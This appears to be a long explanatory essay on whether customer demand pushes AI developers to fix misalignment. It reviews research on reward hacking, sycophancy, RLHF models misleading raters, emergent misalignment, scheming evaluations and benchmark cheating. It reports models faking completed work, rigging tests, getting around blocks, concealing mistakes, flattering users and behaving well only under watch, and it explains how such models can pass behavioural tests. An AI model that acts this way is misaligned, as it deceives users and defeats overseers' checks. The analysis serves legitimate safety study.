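Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade tasks during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model's high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, both get the same score, and work that only looks finished is easier to produce.

A small model shows when this matters. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard part of a task succeeds with probability s and otherwise fails where the grader can see it. If the AI quietly leaves that part out, the grader notices with probability d. The honest attempt passes with probability s and the omission passes with probability 1 − d, so training favours the omission whenever

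s + d < 1.

If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and the grader catches 30% of omissions (both numbers are invented), an omission passes 70% of the time and training favours it. If the grader catches half of omissions, honest attempts do better. The condition holds when tasks are hard (low s) and difficult to check (low d). Greenblatt saw most of the trouble on such tasks. He found that the models barely seemed to try on conceptual writing, which a program can hardly grade.

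He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". It looks to him like a jumble of habits that scored well in training, along with something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models are pursuing a coherent goal of their own or sabotaging his work.

### What commercial incentives would fix

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that within a year developers will have greatly reduced these particular failures, or that the failures will at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gives about a 45% chance that developers will have almost eliminated them by then. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for the new models as the tasks he used were for the old ones. But he thinks it very likely that similar misalignment will persist on work where experts often disagree and quick checks are of little use.

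An appendix to the essay explains why. By commercial incentives Greenblatt means those of a rather short-sighted company seeking power, leaving aside publicity, staff morale and efforts to prevent a long-term catastrophe. This covers more than sales. The company also wants AI to speed up its own research, so it suffers from these failures as a user. It has a strong reason to fix them somehow, and he considers four ways it might do so:

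| How developers might fix the problem | What Greenblatt expects for safety research that is hard to check |
|---|---|
| Collect good training data on tasks that matter for building more capable AI and are fairly easy to verify | Perhaps no particular improvement |
| Concentrate on targets that are easy to measure, and manage despite weaknesses elsewhere | No help |
| Develop better supervision for tasks where people largely agree about quality | Some help, but far from enough to hand the research over to AI |
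| Rely on general methods that carry good behaviour over from some tasks to others | Mostly or fully solves the problem if AI systems aren't secretly working against their developers; little help by default if they are |

Any of these could satisfy a customer whose work is easy to check, so sales alone give the developer little reason to choose the last one. Greenblatt concludes that "commercial incentives don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". He is most concerned about research on how to keep much more capable AI under control. He expects developers to hastily hand this research to AI systems, which will have to do it well without people who can judge the results. Few customers are buying anything like that. He also suspects that companies could fail to fix these problems even where their profits depend on it.

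Commercial pressure could also make the remaining failures harder to find. Companies choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave with users. This favours a model that stops cheating in ordinary use, even if it has only learned to limit its cheating to training. Greenblatt notes that a model with secret long-term aims would behave this way, although other kinds of model would too. Companies may also start training models on real customers' work, because this is a direct way to improve how well the models do it. If so, they might reward undetected cheating.

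The forum LessWrong featured the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The person who selected it summarised its point about customers in the comments: developers fix what customers can "legibly point to", and this kind of misalignment affects the work that customers can't point to. The same person then countered that someone who switched to a model without the problem might find all the software it wrote more pleasant to use, and stay with it without ever being able to say why. Buyers can therefore reward a fix they don't understand, as long as some developer sells a model without the fault and the overall difference is large enough to notice.

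Anthropic acted on part of the problem. At least a month before the essay appeared, one of its suppliers of training tasks told another commenter that the company had set new rules against some of these behaviours. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of the essay, and the commenter found that it left work unfinished less often. The claim about customers predicts this response to failures that users notice, but the response doesn't show whether customers were the reason.

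### The reply from inside a laboratory

The most substantial objection to Greenblatt came from an employee of an AI developer, probably Sam Marks of Anthropic (another commenter calls the writer Sam). He liked the essay, and it persuaded him that these behaviours were more common than he had thought. But he argued that Greenblatt had left out the good news. A few years earlier, many people had thought that models this capable might scheme (secretly subvert training and oversight), persistently seek power, or steer unrelated conversations towards their own ends. He saw no sign of this in current models. He thought Greenblatt had described learned habits, which are easier to detect than a strategy and mostly just make the models less useful.

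If he is right, customers and developers are mostly dealing with failures that they can eventually find. But he thought the worse kinds of misalignment could well appear in more capable systems, and that current models weren't aligned enough to take over alignment research. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had in rare cases taken steps to conceal their mistakes, which he called terrifying to read about. He doubted that the final version had merely learned to hide its mistakes better, but granted that it was reasonable to wonder.

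Greenblatt agreed with much of this but hadn't changed his mind as far, because he had never expected much scheming at this stage. He thought he would have put the chance of scheming at about 2% for a model at the level of Mythos Preview. He was less sure than the employee that no model had tried to game its training, since some of OpenAI's models had reasoned at length about how a grader would judge them. Overall, compared with his earlier view, he now thinks the technical problem is somewhat easier and that AI companies are handling it worse.

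He also admitted that he had wrongly expected companies not to deploy models that obviously cheat, because he thought the cheating would be easy to train away. Companies did deploy them, and people used them. Evidently, customers will still buy a product with a visible failure if it is useful enough.

### Would a misaligned system fail its early tests?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor offer an argument that, if right, makes most of this less worrying. They discuss a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them, and they question whether such a system would ever get the chance. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. Organisations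 trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones, so they would reject early any system that is erratic or takes instructions too literally.

This argument is very strong for errors that happen at random. An agent that misreads one instruction in 100 has only about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of getting through 500 small refunds without a mistake. But an agent that behaves well on small refunds and steals whenever a refund exceeds $10,000 will get through all 500, just as an honest agent would. The clean record doesn't help the manager tell these two apart, and neither would another 5,000 small refunds.

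Raising the stakes gradually helps more. If the shop moves from $50 refunds to $500 and then to $5,000, an agent that begins to steal at $1,000 will cost it a few thousand dollars before the manager gets rid of it. To do serious damage, an agent would have to behave well until the last stage, which means recognising when the stakes are high enough. Less capable systems would probably do this badly, and their attempts would be a warning. Gradual trials protect much less against something like the payment attack, where the harm comes from thousands of copies acting at once, because no single shop's trial resembles that situation.

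A system can pass its early tests and fail later without deceiving anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis from the medical software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The test data included that information, but nobody would have it at the time a prediction was useful. They use this example to explain why careful users adopt AI slowly, and slow adoption does leave time to find such mistakes. But this one was discovered in hospitals, where the stakes were already high. Years of ordinary use can also fail to show whether a product is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers still disagree about the harm from social media.

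### Testing for deception

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on early tests alone, because they recognise that a system might behave well until it has enough power to do otherwise. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it. They can also study a model's internal workings, use AI to help detect deception, and put defences outside the model in case the tests miss something. Inspecting the internals matters most here, because two agents with identical outputs might still differ inside in ways that a developer could detect but a customer couldn't.

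But if the tests look only at behaviour, a system that behaves well when stakes are low will pass unless the testers can make it behave as it would when stakes are high. How developers use the results matters too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist discusses a model that Anthropic submitted to Apollo, an outside evaluator, early in training. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying the model, even within Anthropic. Apollo didn't test the version that was released, but Anthropic said it believed the results would have been more reassuring. The blogger thinks this belief means little, because Anthropic had kept adjusting and retesting the model until a version seemed aligned, and would have stopped there whether that version was aligned or had only learned to seem so.

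Suppose a test misses a deceptive model 10% of the time. If a developer tests ten deceptive versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Retraining between tests is meant to remove the deception, and it may have done so. A new test that was not used in the retraining would give better evidence of whether it did.

Greenblatt isn't confident that testing will show whether AI systems are scheming. If they were scheming by the time they could do all of AI research, he puts the chance of getting evidence he would consider conclusive at about 50%. He thinks companies would probably keep using such systems internally even with good evidence of scheming.

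### Customers who pay for checking

Customers who bring hard tasks to AI have the most to gain from finding hidden failures, and some already spend money on it. A commenter who runs a company that uses AI to look for security flaws in software says a large part of its work is setting up each task so that the model performs properly. The company makes the setting resemble the model's training and gives the model the strong impression that someone can check every aspect of the result. Otherwise, a model that finds no real flaws tends to report false ones. The commenter sees this as a serious obstacle to wider use of AI, so a developer that removed it would presumably win business.

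Some work becomes easier to check with time. Another commenter observed that a strategy memo that nobody can evaluate today may be easy to judge in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. Developers could collect such results and train on them. Customer demand for reliability would then apply to much of the work that now seems impossible to check, though the same commenter doubted that this would help much with alignment research, where experts may still disagree after years.

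A system that behaves well only while stakes are low creates a problem for both kinds of checking. The security company gets good work by convincing the model that someone is watching. This is useful to its customers, but how the model would behave unwatched remains as uncertain as before. Checking the results after six months would catch an agent that stole a large refund, but only after the money had gone. Requiring a clerk's approval for every refund above $1,000 would stop that theft. However, the agent's dishonesty would then cost the shop less, so the shop would pay the developer less to remove it.

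## Experiments on training AI to please buyers

Greenblatt saw released models fake success, but he could only infer how their developers' training had caused this. Researchers who train a model themselves can compare its behaviour before and after. Some have trained models to win an audience's approval and measured how this affects the models' honesty. Others have trained a model to have a fault that customers would complain about, looked for worse behaviour alongside it, and then checked how much of that behaviour fixing the fault removes.

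### Letting shoppers choose the sales pitch

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article they were working from.

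For the sales pitches, the training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two pitches for the same product, reasoning before each one.
2. Twenty simulated shoppers read both pitches, commented on them and chose one to buy from. A larger commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, played all the shoppers from short character sketches. One of the sketches was of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. El and Zou kept the pitch that most of the shoppers chose and discarded the other.
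4. They trained the model to produce more text like the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, they also had it learn to predict the shoppers' comments.

The sales task used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked each message against its source for misconduct. In sales, it flagged pitches that US law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. In the other two tasks, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source.

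The headline results are that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are margins above an even split, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one. The shoppers had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise. The misconduct figures are relative increases in fairly rare behavior.

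Two of the three pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% belongs to a Llama model trained on choices alone, whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Matching each gain with the misconduct of the same model gives a less tidy picture:

| Task | Model | Trained on | Contests won against untrained model | Messages flagged, before and after |
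|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Choices | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Choices and comments | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
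| Elections | Llama | Choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | Choices | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Choices | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The sales result is the weakest. GPT-4o graded every set of messages three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the 1,024 pitches from the untrained Llama model as deceptive, and 28, 26 and 26 after training on choices and comments. So the 14% increase in deceptive pitches comes almost entirely from one low count before training. Qwen's deceptive pitches increased more, but its sales hardly improved, so deception can't have helped its sales much.

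Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence. The number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and the three gradings nearly agreed. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But the same training made Llama invent fewer figures. El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers, voters and readers described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. Deceptive marketing and populist language still increased on average, while election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The experiment shows that training on an audience's approval can make a model less honest even when its instructions tell it to be truthful.

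### What the simulated shoppers could not find out

A simple calculation shows why the audience matters so much. Suppose a share f of the model's pitches contain an invented claim, and a pitch with one beats a pitch without one with probability w. The pitch that survives a contest contains an invention if both pitches do, or if only one does and it wins. The share among the surviving pitches is therefore

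f² + 2f(1 − f)w.

If f is 2% and inventions win 60% of the time, the share rises to about 2.4%. If the model copies the surviving pitches exactly and the contest repeats, the share reaches about 11% after ten rounds. If shoppers spot inventions and w falls to 40%, the same training makes them rarer. (In one round, selection of this kind can at most double the share. Qwen's invented figures more than doubled, so it probably learned something more general from the winning posts than which claims to copy.)

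Whether w is above or below one half depends on what buyers can find out, and the simulated shoppers had only two pitches to choose between. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A real buyer might discover on handling the case that it was made of something else, then return it and leave a bad review. Klein and Leffler's argument about repeat business concerns what happens after the sale, but the experiment ends when the shopper chooses. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge to penalise fabrications.

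In 925 comparisons made by 38 human participants, the trained Llama model's sales pitch won 520 times (56.2%), close to its result with simulated shoppers. This suggests that the simulated shoppers' taste in pitches was realistic. The test couldn't measure returns or repeat purchases, because the participants didn't buy anything and never learned which pitches were accurate. With the posts and campaign statements, people might never find out about inaccuracies. For example, few people who read that a bomb killed 80 will later discover that the article said 78.

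These shoppers are outsiders, like the shoe shop's customers, and a merchant who doesn't check the claims will see a model that wins 56% of contests as a better product. Developers sometimes refuse this kind of work anyway. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safety checks rejected the election task, but the company had no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. Both models in the main experiment have about eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The results don't show whether a more capable model would follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably or produce more convincing lies.

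### Flattery

Advice about a personal quarrel is a credence good. Its quality is hard to judge even afterwards, because someone who takes the advice rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise. This leaves room for *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on 1,604 people in two experiments. Their 2026 version, published in *Science* under the same title, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 people, all in the United States.

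Cheng and colleagues first measured how much 11 widely used models flatter people. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in one of four such disputes, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had a hidden instruction to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

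On a seven-point scale, flattery raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes, and by 1.0 point in the real ones. It reduced their willingness to apologise or make amends by 1.4 and 1.0 points in the imagined disputes, and by half a point in the real ones. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

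Participants also rated the flattering version's answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In the live conversations, they rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Telling people whether a human or an AI had written a reply did not significantly change its effect on their judgement, although they trusted it less if they thought an AI had written it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the harmful behaviour also attracts users. Their experiments, which were large and preregistered, support this for users' first impressions. But they compared the flattering model with one instructed to disapprove, and people may prefer flattery to a scolding without preferring it to fair advice. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they found that people often read neutral replies as agreement.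 The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so the disapproving model may have been less accurate in some of them.

The preference for the flattering version was moderate. In the live conversations, participants rated their likelihood of using it again about 0.6 of a point higher than for the disapproving version. If that is a 13% increase, the disapproving version averaged about 4.7 out of 7, so it hardly drove people away. Participants also stated their intentions after only one conversation, which the researchers had paid them to have. Someone who follows bad advice for a year and loses two friends might feel differently about the product, if she connected the losses with the advice.

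Flattery seems to appeal less to customers when they notice it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained that it was sycophantic. But many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't notice the flattery. The 2025 version of the study reports that they described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. The researchers suggest that preferences might shift if users could recognize it. When they can't, some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who has no say in which chatbot the user consults.

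Reducing flattery need not be difficult. The research team told Stanford University (2026) that they could modify models to make them less sycophantic, and that having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" was enough to make it more critical. Developers are also working on the problem, despite the incentive that Cheng and colleagues describe. In an Associated Press report published by ScienceAlert as *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the *Science* study by pointing to their recent efforts against sycophancy. It is hard to tell from outside whether customers, publicity or conscience prompted those efforts.

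### Correct answers that fail to impress

People paid to rate answers can also reward the wrong thing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the best-known early experiment on this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's ratings. Wen and colleagues had models answer questions and write programs, and asked people to judge the results. They found that training on an imperfect stand-in for correctness taught the models to exploit the judges' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong.

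They then trained the models for correctness, rewarding them only when an answer was right or a program passed every test. The models became more accurate, but people's approval of them rose only slightly, and in some cases fell. On the question-answering task, the training had not improved the models' explanations, which were often unconvincing, and the judges tended to say they were unsure.

This second result counts against the claim that customers will reward better systems. If buyers judged models as these people did, a developer that spent money on making its model more accurate would gain little or nothing. The developer might win them over by also training the model to explain its answers well, but good explanations make wrong answers more convincing too.

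Since then, developers have made more use of automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how they now train models for mathematics and coding using programs that check the outcome. A confident explanation does not affect the result of such a check, but a model can still find a way to pass it without doing the task. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. The survey also cites recent evidence that reward hacking generalises widely beyond the tasks on which a model learned it.

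### When cheating spreads

Developers have a commercial reason to stop reward hacking. A customer who asks an agent to repair a program and later finds that it rigged the tests instead has paid for nothing. If the training that teaches a model to cheat also makes it dangerous in other ways, fixing the cheating to please customers could have much larger safety benefits than those customers realize.

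There is good evidence of such a connection. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe how some of them discovered *emergent misalignment* in 2025. They had trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked about unrelated things, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though nobody had trained it to do so.

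A developer would not choose to train on a dataset full of sabotaged code. But *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, traced the same kind of spread of misalignment to cheating in the sort of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own products. Training on human ratings did not fully undo this. Dubiński and colleagues describe the remaining misalignment as dependent on context.

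*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar connection when it compared training runs in which models learned to reward hack with runs in which they never did. Misalignment rose clearly around the time a model began to reward hack, and didn't rise in the other runs. The comparison isn't perfect, because the runs were grouped by what the models learned rather than assigned at random. Still, the result is what one would expect if learning to reward hack caused the wider misconduct.

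This is probably the best experimental support for the claim that customer demand for reliable AI gives developers an incentive to fix misalignment. A developer that closes the loopholes in its coding tasks only because customers are tired of fake repairs may also prevent misconduct that no customer has complained about. Customers would then be funding work that also benefits people who don't pay for it.

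### Repairs that work in conversation

A developer can close loopholes before training only if it finds them first. One that discovers the problem late may prefer to train the finished model further on examples of good behaviour, which is often easier. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Models could then give acceptable answers to ordinary questions but still misbehave when a question contained a reminder of the code.

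They measured the effect of such reminders in more detail by mixing the insecure code and the good conversations in a single round of training. Then they asked open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They put each question both plainly and with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a *Python string*, meaning a piece of text inside a program. The shares of misaligned answers were:

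| Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation seemed to show almost no misconduct when asked plain questions. The misconduct returned when the prompt included a harmless instruction, similar to one a business might send when its own software will read the answer. The misconduct was therefore most frequent in a setting where a person might never see it. Some misconduct remained even when only 5% of the training mix was insecure code.

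The reminder doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were all safe except for some fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. It did as well as the original model on a standard truthfulness test that didn't mention the sea, so a buyer comparing their scores would not have noticed the problem.

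These experiments were small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge. They trained the model to imitate examples, while reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error. The repairs often reduced misconduct even when the reminder was present. But companies' training data is also a mixture in which good examples heavily outnumber bad ones, so the same thing could happen there. Penalising visible signs of misconduct during training can also teach a model to conceal it.

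### Giving permission to cheat

Another remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating on these tasks is allowed. The model may go on cheating, but it no longer learns to do something its developer has forbidden, so the cheating is less likely to lead to other misbehavior. *Shallow Beliefs* found that models trained this way scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic has used the method in training its own models.

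In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, inoculation removed misconduct on ordinary questions, but wording similar to the permission could bring it back, even if the new wording meant the opposite. This effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but neither condition eliminated it. Both conditions are closer to how developers use the method in practice.

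*Shallow Beliefs* also tested giving the permission earlier, by training a model on artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief even under hostile questioning and in debate, and it described its own cheating more favourably. However, the training did not protect it against the wider misalignment. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor test of whether a fix has worked.

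Customers have little reason to ask for inoculation, because it targets misconduct they don't see and doesn't itself stop the cheating they do see. A developer that adopts it therefore needs another motive, such as its own use of the model or fear of a disaster. Training on good conversations can end most complaints from people who chat with the model while leaving the fault in place elsewhere. Closing the loopholes addresses both the cheating and the unseen misconduct, but it takes more work, so a developer guided only by complaints may stop at training on good conversations.

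How far complaints would push a developer to do more depends on how often customers encounter the trigger that brings the misconduct back. Programmers would encounter a Python format all the time, so a developer with many programmers as customers would soon hear about the problem. But if a trigger appears in one request in 10,000, and the model misbehaves in 5% of those, a business that sends 1,000 requests a day will see one bad answer about every 200 days and will probably attribute it to chance. A developer that handles 100 million requests a day will produce 500 bad answers daily.

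## Measurements of reliability and cheating in released models

If customers get developers to fix their products, the models on sale should have improved at whatever customers complain about most. When Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people around the world about AI, the concern they mentioned most often was unreliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites this finding and measures how much more reliable agents have become. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the paper, also wrote the essay in which they predicted that poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense.

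### Two years of reliability scores

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The team used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as finding facts on the web and combining them with the contents of a file. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds and change or cancel bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

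Every agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways without changing their meaning, altered the data format, and made the agent's tools fail at random with 20% probability. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model checked the records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

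They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields like aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- *Robustness* is whether it still works when a tool fails, the data looks different or someone words the request another way.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence tells the user when it will be right.
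- *Safety*, which they define narrowly, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

One measure of consistency uses only the results of an agent's attempts. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² for that task. Four successes in five attempts give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because the score measures consistency regardless of ability.

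To see why consistency matters to a buyer, suppose an agent handles 90% of the shoe shop's refunds correctly. If its mistakes fall at random, it will get five refunds in a row right only 59% of the time (0.9^5). If it always fails on the same 10%, say orders paid for with two cards, the manager can give those to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. Both agents are 90% accurate, but the shop can use the predictable one with much less checking.

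An agent's stated confidence may or may not help a manager decide which of its work to check. An agent is well *calibrated* if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It *discriminates* well if it reports more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right and reports 90% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but the manager still doesn't know which refunds to check.

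Overall reliability rose only a little in 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The separate measures moved very differently:

| Quality | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Same result each time | Little change, and still low |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Coping with faulty tools and new data formats | Most models already did well |
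| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench; no better on GAIA, and worse in some of the newest models |
| Keeping to the rules | Clear improvement, with far fewer violations |

Rabanser and colleagues think the progress in calibration and rule-following suggests that developers deliberately trained for both. But the most common violation for every model was still charging or refunding the wrong amount, a highly visible failure similar to the shoe shop's double refunds.

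These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent setup used on each. On τ-bench, each task counts for almost 4% of the score. The most recent models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

### When every supplier has the same fault

The three providers' leading models had similar overall reliability, which the team describes as a plateau across the industry. This leaves a dissatisfied buyer with no better provider to switch to. In the earlier example, the developer fixed the fault that caused double refunds because 10% of its customers would otherwise have left. If rival agents paid refunds twice just as often, perhaps only 2% would leave. The developer would then lose $20 million by leaving the fault in place, which is less than the $40 million cost of fixing it.

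Similar scores could also result from strong competition, with rivals quickly copying each other's improvements. A developer that made its agent much more consistent could win customers from all the others. Buyers also have some choice already, since Claude models were better calibrated than most and models differed substantially in how well they handled reworded instructions.

Customer pressure for reliability is also weak because many buyers have a person checking the work. Programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their inconsistency, because they can review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but a bad replacement for a clerk. Demand for consistency could therefore grow as businesses try to run agents without supervision.

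### What a reliability score can hide

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would conceal tail risk. Suppose two agents each score 0.8 for consistency, robustness and predictability, but one never breaks a rule and the other does serious harm in one task in 100. To calculate safety, the team multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1, which gives the agents safety scores of 1.00 and 0.99. Averaging all four dimensions would give them 0.850 and 0.848, a difference few buyers would care about. The team treats any decline in safety as a problem that gains elsewhere can't offset.

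The safety score has a milder version of the same weakness. Severity can't exceed 1, so one wrong charge counts as much as an attack on the whole payment system if the judge rates both as highly severe.

The team also warns that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user didn't intend. They didn't try to measure whether agents do this. If the refund agent made its false promises every time, it would get a perfect score for consistent results.

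### More skilful cheating, but perhaps not more of it

Tests for cheating come closer to measuring misalignment, because an agent that cheats can usually tell that its user wouldn't want it to. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found cheating in models from several developers. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by getting hold of an existing solution. Later that year, in *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave three commercial coding agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly, and the researchers also saw misaligned behaviour in Google's Gemini CLI.

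Asking a model not to cheat didn't help much in 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from METR in which a model cheated 80% of the time both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when METR asked the model to use methods the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when METR told it that Alzheimer's researchers would use the result.

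Rogero wrote his review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Early systems found tricks by accident, while recent ones often plan them and may look for another when someone blocks the first. For example, after developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the models' agents tried other commands to get around the block.

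He finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark, found the same trend, but with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, another benchmark, found less cheating overall in more capable models. It compares how often an agent's code passes tests the agent can see with how often it passes hidden ones. If code passes 90% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the 20-point gap suggests that the agent worked towards the tests at the expense of the task.

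The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend either. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat on tests of hacking skill without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss attempts.

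The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Greenblatt often got an honest answer by asking, but given AISI's results, a customer can't count on that working with other models and tasks.

Some differences between these studies probably come from how hard the tasks were. Suppose a model cheats only when it can't solve a task honestly. If it solves a share s honestly and cheats on a share q of the rest, its cheating rate is

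(1 − s)·q.

If a model solves half its tasks honestly (s = 50%) and cheats on 40% of the rest (q = 40%), it cheats on 20% of all tasks. If its successor solves 80% honestly and cheats just as often when stuck, the rate falls to 8%. On harder tasks, where the successor again solves half, the rate returns to 20%. Another researcher in Rogero's review, Kunvar Thaman, found that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may start again on harder versions. A customer who gives a better model more ambitious work could therefore see as much cheating as before.

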